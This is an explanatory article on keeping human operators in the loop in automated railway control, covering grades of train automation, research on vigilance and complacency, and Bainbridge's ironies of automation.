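# Keeping human operators in the loop in automated railway control

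## What work is left for people when trains and signalling are automated?

Railway automation means using equipment to drive trains, keep them apart and set their routes, work that drivers and signallers used to do by hand. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, with an operator in the cab, and metros with no staff on board began running in 1981. Some staff moved to control rooms and platforms. Others stayed in the cab, where they now watch the equipment drive the train and step in when it fails. Researchers have doubted for decades that people can do this job well, and the doubt matters more as more railways create such jobs.

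### Who controls a train

A fast train can need a kilometre or more to stop, often further than its driver can see, and it cannot swerve, so railways do not rely on drivers to avoid other trains. A traffic controller (called a signaller or dispatcher in some countries) reserves a route for each train by clearing signals and setting the points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. Safety equipment called the interlocking blocks any command that would send two trains onto the same piece of line or move the points beneath a train. A network controller oversees a larger region and decides which trains to hold, divert or cancel when the timetable breaks down.

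The driver controls the train's speed and watches the line ahead. On-board staff, where a railway employs them, look after doors and passengers. The remote operator, a newer role, can diagnose a fault, authorise a movement or drive the train from outside it.

Two systems share the driver's work. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes the train only if the train breaks a speed limit or passes the point where it must stop. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train by accelerating, holding a speed and stopping at the platform. ATP supervises ATO, so it brakes the train if ATO drives too fast, just as it would with a human driver. European countries built many incompatible kinds of ATP for their main lines. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common standard meant to replace them, and it also shows the driver the permitted speed on a screen in the cab.

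Two Washington metro trains collided in 2009, killing nine people. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. Although that signalling protects trains rather than driving them, the transit agency switched off automatic driving and restored it only in 2024 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026).

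Control rooms have the same two layers, protection and automation. The interlocking provides the protection, much as ATP does on the train. Many railways have added automatic route setting, which uses the timetable to request each route from the interlocking as the train approaches. The traffic controller then monitors the routes instead of setting them.

### The grades of automation

Railways use a scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the grade of automation (GoA), to describe how far a train drives itself. The current edition of the IEC's standard for urban railways covers GoA1 to GoA4 (IEC, 2025). The IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), written for lines without continuous supervision of trains, uses GoA0 for driving on sight, as a tram driver does in a street. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*,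 Niels Brandenburger, a human factors specialist at the German Aerospace Center, explains that the scale sorts the work into four groups: safe movement, speed, doors and disruptions. In ordinary service, the work is divided roughly as follows, though details vary from line to line.

| Grade | Speed | Watching the track | Doors | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver or on-board staff | Driver and traffic controller |
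| GoA1 | Driver, with ATP behind | Driver | Driver or on-board staff | Driver and traffic controller |
| GoA2 | ATO, with ATP behind | Driver | Driver, sometimes with automatic opening | Driver and traffic controller |
| GoA3 | ATO, with ATP behind | Barriers or sensors | Attendant on board | Attendant and control centre |
| GoA4 | ATO, with ATP behind | Barriers or sensors | Automatic | Control centre, remote operator, staff sent to the train |

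When a line moves from GoA1 to GoA2, the driver stays in the same seat, but the job changes from driving the train under a machine's supervision to supervising the machine that drives it. ATP still checks the speed, so the driver is mostly there to catch what ATP cannot detect: somebody on the track, a coat caught in a door, a smell of burning, or a train that has stopped short of the platform.

In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a study for the European Union's rail research programme, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) expect this change to expose drivers to underload, boredom, fatigue and fading skill. They based this forecast on a desk analysis of Swedish operations and did not measure these effects. The same project also ran a joint simulation of GoA2 in the Netherlands with a driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. The controllers' workload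 rose because the information from ATO did not fit their existing traffic management software and procedures.

The last column of the table includes people at every grade. Brandenburger argues from this that the scale is misleading, because it suggests that each grade transfers more work from person to machine until none remains. He thinks engineers will achieve the first 70 or 80 per cent of main-line automation, especially routine driving, but will struggle with the rest. The percentages are only illustrative, and his list of what makes up the rest is more useful: places where ATP is unavailable, obstacles that sensors miss, malfunctions that are hard to diagnose, bad weather, and football crowds forcing the doors. For these cases, he would keep a person available remotely for the automation to call on.

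Some metros have run trains without staff for forty years, largely by using tunnels, fences and platform doors to prevent difficult situations.

### One journey at three grades

Take a train standing at one station and bound for the next, three minutes away.

At GoA1, the traffic controller or the route-setting equipment requests the route, and the interlocking locks the points and allows the train to proceed. The driver checks the platform, closes the doors, confirms that the line ahead is clear and applies power. Once the train is moving, the driver must remember the gradient and the next speed limit, watch for signals and for people near the line, shut off power in good time and begin braking at a familiar bridge or signal post, or a little earlier if the rails are wet. ATP compares the train's speed throughout the journey with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time,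 but does not apply the brakes if the driver does the job properly.

At GoA2, the route is set in the same way, and the driver still closes the doors and then presses a start button. ATO accelerates the train, holds its speed and brakes it to a stop at the platform mark. Railwaynews' *Paris Metro Line 13 Automation* reports that acceleration and braking are automatic on that line, while the driver manages the doors and safety functions. For three minutes, the driver watches the track and the screen. If a person is standing on the line, neither ATO nor ATP will normally detect them, so the driver has to apply the emergency brake.

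At GoA4, a timer closes the train and platform doors together, sensors confirm that nothing is caught, and the train leaves without anyone needing to act. A screen in a control centre elsewhere shows the train's position on the line, along with those of all the other trains.

If a door will not close, the GoA1 driver, who was about to use the controls anyway, goes to look or asks a colleague on the platform. The GoA2 driver does much the same, since the doors are still part of that job. At GoA4 the equipment tries the door again a few times and then raises an alarm. The person who answers it was probably attending to something else, and has to work out which train it is, find the right camera, speak to the passengers and perhaps send somebody from the station. GoA4 therefore spares people the three minutes of watching, but they know less about the situation when something goes wrong.

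### Stages, levels and loops

The grades describe whole trains. For single tasks, researchers use a finer scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

Their best-known scale has ten levels of automation for decisions. At the lowest level, the person decides everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and higher still it informs the person only on request. At the top level, it acts without regard to the person. Later researchers combined stages and levels into a single measure, the degree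 of automation, which rises when the machine has more authority within a stage or when automation extends to later stages.

Traffic control illustrates these stages. A screen that collects train positions automates information gathering. A warning that two trains will need the same junction at 10:42 automates analysis. Software that recommends which train should go first automates part of the decision, and automatic route setting automates the action.

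Applied to the cab, the scheme shows how unevenly GoA2 automates the driver's tasks, a difference that a single grade number doesn't show. Speed control, which is needed throughout the journey, is highly automated at all four stages, so the driver has almost nothing to do. Obstacles on the track are rare, but the driver handles all four stages alone: spotting the obstacle, recognising what it is, deciding to brake, and braking.

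The phrase "human in the loop" needs care because people use it for very different arrangements. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors or brakes. A person in an information loop is only kept up to date and is not expected to act. The paper mainly criticises AI software that makes decisions about people, where it finds no real loop at all. That objection largely doesn't apply to railways, because a train has sensors, brakes and a path between them. The paper's practical questions are still relevant, including whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or waits for a positive instruction.

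On a railway the answers come out quite cleanly:

- A GoA1 driver acts in the control loop. Without the driver's hand on the controls the train does not slow for its station, and only ATP stands behind.
- A controller watching an unattended train that is running normally receives information. Most of the time nothing flows back.
- A GoA2 driver on the move holds a veto. The train carries on unless the driver stops it.

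The GoA2 driver's start button is different again, because the train does not leave a station until the driver presses it. If the driver falls asleep between stations, however, the train keeps going and almost always arrives safely, without anyone noticing the lapse. The driver is therefore "in the loop" at the platform, but the term somewhat overstates their role during the rest of the trip.

An operator with a veto can stop only the problems they notice, which depends on what psychologists call situation awareness and vigilance. Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, a traffic controller sees that a freight train is late, understands that it will block a junction, and foresees which passenger train will have to wait. Dressler and colleagues describe vigilance as the ability to sustain attention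 for a period. It tends to decline during a watch (the vigilance decrement), and people who have only been supervising are often slow to notice a failure and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Monitoring-only supervision, where a person's normal work is just watching, depends on both abilities.

### Where automation stands in late 2026

Unattended trains are now common on new metros, especially in China. In *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), the Chinese Association of Metros (中国城市轨道交通协会) counted 71 fully automatic lines in 25 mainland cities on 30 June 2026. Their total length was 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km operated at GoA4. Fully automatic lines still make up less than a sixth of the country's urban rail, but they accounted for 54 per cent of the length that opened in 2025, according to the association's *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026).

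World totals are less certain. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of GoA4 metro at the end of 2023, or 11 per cent of all metro length. Sixty cities had at least one such line, up from 13 in 2000. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the Paris-based operator RATP Dev, gives a current total of just over 2,300 km, with about 1,000 km of it in China. That figure for China is hard to reconcile with the Chinese association's own, higher count. Using the association's count instead brings the world total to somewhat more than 3,000 km, allowing for differences in how each body defines a metro.

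Paris suggests that the supervising driver is not a passing phase, although these figures can give that impression. RATP Group's *Métro automatique* (2025) lists five of the city's metro lines at GoA4, which is driverless, ten at GoA2, where a driver supervises, and one at GoA1. RATP has also put automatic driving on the central section of the RER A, a regional line with more than a million passengers a day.

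Main lines are further behind. They have level crossings, open platforms, animals, trespassers, and a mix of freight and passenger trains. Most European projects are working towards GoA2 over ETCS, and some are only now testing it. Siemens Mobility (2026) announced a demonstration in Finland this year, which it described as the first in the Nordic countries. The company promises 30 per cent more capacity and energy savings of over 30 per cent, but these figures are the supplier's hopes for the technology, not results from Finnish service.

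The boldest recent claim for automation comes from AutomatedTrain, a German research project with about €42 million of federal money, which Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented in September 2026. A Siemens executive said in the company's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project "demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". The train prepared itself for service, ran its own checks, drove from the sidings to a platform with no driver and reacted to obstacles on the way.

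The achievement is real but narrower than the announcement implies. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's own handbook, says the driverless run took place at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, at no more than 40 km/h. A second train ran on the Stuttgart suburban network, but only to test obstacle detection in shadow mode, where the software monitors the line without controlling the train. *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) describes an earlier Dutch trial, in 2023, in which a train without passengers drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station. The German design can switch between GoA2 and GoA4, so a train could leave the sidings unattended and then pick up a supervising driver for the day's service. If main lines adopt this arrangement, unattended running in the yard will not reduce the hours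 that drivers spend monitoring.

Copenhagen plans to run unattended (GoA4) trains throughout its suburban network, the S-Bane. In February, Stadler (2026) announced an order for 226 of them, worth around €3 billion, for what the manufacturers call the world's largest open railway with unattended trains. According to Megaproject (2026), the first trains are due to enter service in 2032 and the last to be delivered in 2040. Until the trains are running, the project cannot show how an unattended open railway copes with disruption.

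Nearly every transit system in the United States still keeps an operator on board, ABC News reported in October. The main exception is Honolulu, which has a driverless elevated line that will reach 19 miles. Los Angeles is studying an automated line under the Santa Monica Mountains. In April, the Washington metro's board backed a nearly $1 billion plan to upgrade the Red Line with platform barriers and other safety equipment. Its trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. Randy Clarke, who heads the agency, said it would still need workers to maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies.

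## Why does attention fail when little happens?

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They knew the work and wanted to do it well, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the study of the problem to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began researching it for the air force.

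Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. The watcher had to report the skips, and a full watch lasted two hours. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a skip.

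Detection dropped by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council. Other laboratories found similar declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce three of their curves, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one, and from around 70 to just above 50 per cent in the other two.

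Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Some watchers had a telephone beside them and knew that a message might come. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but when a message after an hour urged them to try harder, they detected far more signals. Eye fatigue is unlikely to explain that improvement. Other watchers were told to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone", which it did after an hour, but this did not affect their performance.

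The size of the loss depends a good deal on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and concluded that for stationary signals, such as a flash of light, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. He attributed the bigger losses with moving signals to eye fatigue. He complained that few experimenters had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and he called the decrement "more presumed than established". Later experiments have reproduced the decrement often enough to remove that doubt, but his finding about its size is still a useful corrective to the idea that watchers stop noticing signals after half an hour.

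Some newer tasks produce a decline much faster. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends one in which pictures appear for 800 milliseconds each, except for one in ten that stays for 1,120. People start missing the longer ones within three minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon.

### What makes a signal easy to miss

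People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are common. People who train with frequent signals also do better in later tests than people who train with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. This is a problem for railways, where a good safety record means that staff seldom see what they are watching for.

People also miss more signals when they have to watch more events that need no response. In a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett, a bar of light moved in pairs of jumps, and a signal was a pair whose second jump was slightly longer. There were 15 signals in 80 minutes. People caught about 90 per cent of them at five pairs a minute, but only about 30 per cent at 30 pairs a minute. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, objected that the faster rate also made signals a smaller share of what people saw, so the experiment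 could not separate the two causes. But later experimenters held that share constant and still found worse detection at faster rates.

Attention is more likely to fail when a task relies on memory. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman compared two listening tasks. In one, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from the sound alone. In the other, they heard a repeated tone and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Over 45 minutes, people became worse at telling signals from non-signals only when they had to remember the standard and the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute. Train drivers face both kinds of task. They can see that a speed needle has passed a red mark without remembering anything, but to notice that the train is braking a little later than usual, they have to remember when it usually brakes.

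Better displays improve detection by making signals stronger or making them last longer, up to about four seconds. People generally detect sounds better than sights, partly because they cannot look away from a sound. Reece adjusted a line-judging task to each person's eyesight. People who could tell the lines apart 90 per cent of the time did not decline during the watch. Those at 75 per cent declined sharply, and those at 60 per cent declined less steeply.

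Studies of complicated displays disagree. Jerison found that when people watched three dials instead of one, the decline in detection began earlier, with the first signals. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the participants missed many signals throughout.

### Seeing a signal and deciding to report it

Early vigilance researchers mostly counted the signals people caught. That count depends on both how well the watcher can tell a signal from its background and how sure the watcher wants to be before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Donald Broadbent brought it into vigilance research at a symposium in 1961.

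Signal detection theory treats every observation as a quantity of evidence that a signal is present. Signals produce more evidence on average than non-signals, but both vary, so a non-signal sometimes produces more evidence than a signal. The watcher sets a threshold, called the criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting one that is not there is a false alarm.

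Write H for the share of signals that the watcher reports and F for the share of non-signals that the watcher wrongly reports. The function z turns a share into a distance along a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A criterion of zero lies halfway between them, and a positive criterion means the watcher demands stronger evidence.

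Suppose a watcher begins with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms. The z-scores of these rates are about 1 and −1, so sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the criterion is 0. An hour later, hits have fallen to 69 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent. The z-scores are now about 0.5 and −1.5, so sensitivity is still 2, but the criterion has risen to 0.5. Hits fell because the watcher became less willing to report signals, while the ability to see them stayed the same.

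The same drop in hits could have other causes, which only the false alarms reveal:

| What happened | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Watcher became less willing to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Watcher became less able to tell signal from background | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Watcher stopped attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

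The last row can mislead researchers. Someone who daydreams for part of the watch reports nothing during those spells, whether or not a signal is there. Klein and Feltmate point out that the resulting figures look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater caution, although neither has changed while the person is watching.

### Why rarity makes people cautious

A watcher who wanted to make as few errors as possible would have to become very cautious if faults were rare. The theory gives the best criterion as

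c = ln(β) / d′, where β = (non-faults ÷ faults) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If there is one fault per 1,000 observations, sensitivity is 2, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, then β is 999, its natural logarithm is about 6.9, and the best criterion is about 3.45. A watcher who uses this criterion catches only 0.7 per cent of the faults, but it is still the best because it minimises total errors. A person who never reports anything makes one error in 1,000 observations, while a person who keeps the criterion at zero will usually catch the fault but will also raise about 160 false alarms.

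If a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to about 1 and the best criterion returns to zero. The watcher then catches 84 per cent of faults, which justifies the 160 false alarms. But a railway would struggle to tolerate them if each one triggered an emergency brake application. Supervisors and passengers would notice every needless stop, while years might pass before the watcher missed a fault.

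A clearer signal is a better solution. With a sensitivity of 4, and with misses and false alarms weighted equally, an operator using the best criterion catches about 61 per cent of the same rare faults and raises only one false alarm in 10,000 observations.

People on watch report signals less readily when signals are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and asked them to report any row with a slightly larger disc. These signals made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows. When signals were common, people reported more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. As the watch went on, they grew somewhat more cautious about reporting, especially when signals were rare, but they did not get worse at telling signals from other rows.

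Telling people that misses are serious may not be enough to counter this. Reece describes an experiment by Levine in which the penalty for errors affected the criterion, and another by Williges in which it had no significant effect once people knew how common signals were. Laboratory penalties are small, and a driver who fears killing somebody has a stronger motive than a student collecting points. But a driver who has seen ten thousand clear stretches of track still has good reason to expect the next one to be clear.

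### Rival explanations of the decrement

Signal detection theory describes what changes during a watch, but not why. The four most influential explanations differ on whether the watcher has too much to do or too little.

The **depleted resources** account holds that watching is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than the watcher can replace it. If so, attention should decline more steeply when events come quickly, signals are faint or the task burdens memory, and it should recover after rest. Parasuraman's listening experiment fits this account well, as do people's own reports. In several experiments they rated the workload of watching above that of mental arithmetic, and in one their ratings of fatigue rose by 120 per cent in 40 minutes. Stress hormones also rise during a watch.

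**Underload and mind-wandering.** The opposite view is that the task demands too little. Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015), in *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, define underload as demand so low that performance suffers, as distinct from a job that is merely easy. They describe a theory by Mark Young and Neville Stanton in which a person's mental capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task, leaving less available when demand suddenly rises. In other versions, the person's thoughts drift elsewhere. If either explanation is right, extra work should help, at least up to a point. The long watches with up to 36 sources support this, as do experiments in which Joel Warm and his colleagues made the judgements more demanding. Loeb and his colleagues found that beyond a fairly low level, more demand brought the decrement back.

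**Changing control of attention.** David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed in 2015 that people's capacity for attention stays constant, but they gradually lose the ability, or the will, to keep it on the task. Their minds wander even though the task needs as much attention as before. If so, lapses should become more common with time, and people should recover quickly when something renews their interest. The quick recovery after Mackworth's telephone message fits this account, and is hard to explain if an hour of watching had used up a capacity that only rest could restore.

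The decrement may be just a **criterion shift**, in which watchers report fewer signals as they learn how rare signals are. They arrive expecting too many, often because the practice session was full of them. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. It predicts that false alarms will fall along with hits and that the decrement will disappear if signals become more common during the watch. Reece got the second result, and got it again by adding artificial signals without changing the number of real ones.

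Learning cannot fully explain the decline, however. A half-hour break completely restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, though it should not have made them forget how rare the signals were. In 1963 Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor also found that sensitivity fell even in a forced-choice version of a clock test, in which people had to choose an answer every time and caution could not affect the score.

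Researchers have disagreed about loss of sensitivity ever since. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that watchers consistently became more cautious but seldom lost sensitivity, and that the loss was about 20 per cent when it occurred. But in 1995 See and colleagues analysed 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in most of the conditions.

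Many of those losses in sensitivity may be artefacts, because watchers in easy tasks raise so few false alarms that a fall in the rate is hard to detect. Suppose a watcher only becomes more cautious, so that hits fall from 84 to 69 per cent and false alarms from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. In 200 observations, that is roughly the difference between one false alarm and none. A researcher who misses this fall and treats the false alarm rate as fixed will calculate that sensitivity has dropped from about 3.6 to 3.1, although it has not changed.

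Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this in 2016. They asked people to report words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in names of other creatures that could easily cause false alarms. Comparing responses to the targets and these lures, they found that people grew more cautious but did not lose sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical and methodological problems, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored large parts of the older literature.

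A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength. Greater caution shifts the curve sideways, poorer sensitivity flattens it, and lapses cause people to miss even the most obvious signals. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a large earlier data set and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the robust findings are greater caution and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think that sensitivity may fall in some demanding tasks, and expect no single explanation to cover every case.

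For a driver watching the track, lapses of attention are probably the bigger danger when the hazard is obvious, because a person standing between the rails requires no deliberation. Caution about responding matters more when the signs are doubtful, such as a faint smell of burning or a noise that might mean nothing.

### Is the task itself the problem?

Peter Hancock, a human factors psychologist, made a more basic objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). He called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. People can watch for a long time when they choose what to watch and care about what they find. Their performance declines, he argued, when somebody else designs a dull display, decides what counts as a signal and makes them watch. Psychologists then treat the decline as a flaw in human attention, though the task does much to cause it.

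Comparisons with real driving give this some support. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as an isolated watcher and rare signals, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on car drivers' vigilance. In tasks that were part of normal driving, only 36 per cent of the features were present on average. The original studies did not report whether another 46 per cent were present, so only about 18 per cent clearly differed. Even so, this is a good reason not to apply percentages from Mackworth's clock directly to train drivers, or to rely on them alone to support the claim, made famous by Lisanne Bainbridge, that people cannot monitor machines effectively.

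The decline does appear outside bare laboratory tasks, however. The wartime radar crews showed it before Mackworth built his clock. During three hours of simulated sentry duty, soldiers became slower to spot pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops in a realistic scene. Jumping spiders show something similar. In an experiment of about 12 minutes, their detection rate fell from 57 to 40 per cent, and caffeine reduced the decline in a follow-up. Dolphins, by contrast, kept detecting target sounds for 120 hours, possibly because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time.

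None of this refutes Hancock, since commanders and experimenters imposed these tasks too. His explanation would also apply to railways, because a GoA2 driver has not chosen to watch an empty track and cannot decide to watch something more interesting. If imposed watching causes the decline, monitoring-only supervision reproduces that cause. His argument does change the remedy, which then depends more on redesigning the work than on selecting or exhorting the people who do it.

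### Complacency

The classic experiments did not involve automation. People who supervise a machine also judge how far they can trust it, so they may check it too little. Pilots and accident investigators called this complacency long before anyone measured its effects.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues reported what they believed was the first clear experimental evidence of the problem. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the work as a journal article the following year, and it became the standard reference. The team had 24 adults use a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The team warned participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any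 malfunctions it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some people the automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) in every block, for others it caught 9 (56.25 per cent) in every block, and for the rest it alternated between the two from block to block. When it missed one, the failure was silent because a green "OK" light stayed on. The person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

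People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the failures. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the 12 blocks. Before the automation came on, both groups had detected malfunctions equally well by hand. When the team switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

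When the automation's reliability was constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high or low. People did poorly even when the automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so failures were frequent. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed idea of how a machine behaves early on and stop questioning it, and that variation in reliability keeps them questioning it. The experiment recorded what people detected but not how often they looked at the gauges, so it is better evidence that complacency impairs detection than that people neglected the gauges.

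The result is easy to confuse with fatigue or with the vigilance decrement, since all three end in missed faults:

- Fatigue comes from lost sleep, long hours or tiring work, and it affects many tasks at once. In one simulated radar task, detection fell from 100 to 70 per cent as people went from 6 to 66 hours without sleep.
- The vigilance decrement develops during a single watch, often within half an hour, in people who may have slept perfectly well. It needs no automation, and a short break can reverse it.
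- Complacency depends on what a person believes about a particular machine. A rested driver can be complacent in the first minute of a shift. In the 1992 experiment, people with constant automation did just as well as the others at steering and fuel management, which would be surprising if they were simply tired.

Fatigue and over-reliance on automation can occur together, and a tired person has an extra reason to leave the checking to the machine. Vigilance devices in the cab require the driver to respond regularly. They are designed to detect sleep and incapacity, and do not test whether the driver is checking the automation.

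The 1993 article added a second experiment in which people only had to monitor the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency thus appeared when other work competed for attention. This finding fits a traffic controller who is on the telephone while routes are set automatically better than it fits a GoA2 driver between stations, who is more likely to struggle because there is nothing else to do.

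Railway equipment is far more reliable than automation that misses one malfunction in eight. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to those on a railway by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who were also working on other tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than early, so time on watch added to the effect of trusting the machine.

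## Why is it hard to take over a system one has only watched?

After noticing a failure, an operator has to work out what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out, often quickly and after hours of doing nothing of the kind. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a job spent watching leaves people badly prepared for this. The paper deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. In a 2017 tribute, Barry Strauch, a retired American accident investigator, counted 1,800 scholarly works that cited it.

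### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think of operators as slow and unreliable automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, which are seldom easy, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge called this an irony because the attempt to remove people makes the few things they still do more important. Her argument depends on several claims about people, some much better supported than others.

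Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that manual skill fades without use. When experienced plant operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Experts who have spent years watching lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, and may start to behave like novices. They have to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the system or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal running would demand.

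Her evidence for this claim was indirect. The studies she cited compared novices with experienced operators and did not follow experts through a long period of monitoring. Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising instrument failures. If train driving is similar, drivers will keep their braking skills longer than their habit of thinking ahead.

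Bainbridge also held that knowledge of a process grows only through use and feedback. People readily recall what they use often, and a lecture about a fault means little to somebody who has never dealt with one. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Her claim about knowledge is also empirical, but the word "only" is its weak point, since she thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. A railway with decades of automatic driving could test the concern about later operators by comparing drivers who used to drive by hand with drivers who never have.

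Even an operator with recently practised skills and deep knowledge needs a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge pointed out that this picture consists more of predictions and tentative decisions than of raw readings. For example, the operator may expect a tank to be full in ten minutes and plan to leave a valve alone until then. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

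Operators' habit of arriving early is suggestive, but it is only a custom, and it comes from plants with many interacting parts. A train driver needs to know less: the train's position and speed, what the next signal or speed limit requires, and how well the brakes are working. The cab screen shows some of this at a glance. A traffic controller who has to take back control of a busy junction, with late trains and promises made by telephone to keep track of, is much closer to Bainbridge's plant operator.

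Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for rare faults for long is too strong as she worded it. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that effective visual attention to a source on which little happens is "impossible" beyond about half an hour. In his experiments, detection declined but did not collapse. Her practical observations are more useful. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

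The last premise is mostly conceptual. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, using more information and less time, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. At best, the operator can judge whether they look acceptable, and it is hard to see why that judgement should override the computer's if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

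This argument is weakest where a person can judge a result without being able to reproduce the decision, or has information the computer lacks. A GoA2 driver can't tell whether ATO has chosen the most economical speed, but can see when the train is overrunning the platform. The driver can also see a person on the track, whom the equipment normally can't detect. The argument applies better to software that decides the order of trains through a junction. A controller may find the software's choice odd but be unable to tell in the time available whether the obvious alternative would cause worse delays twenty miles away.

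Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was among the worst kinds of job because it is very boring and carries great responsibility, but gives operators no chance to acquire the qualities they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

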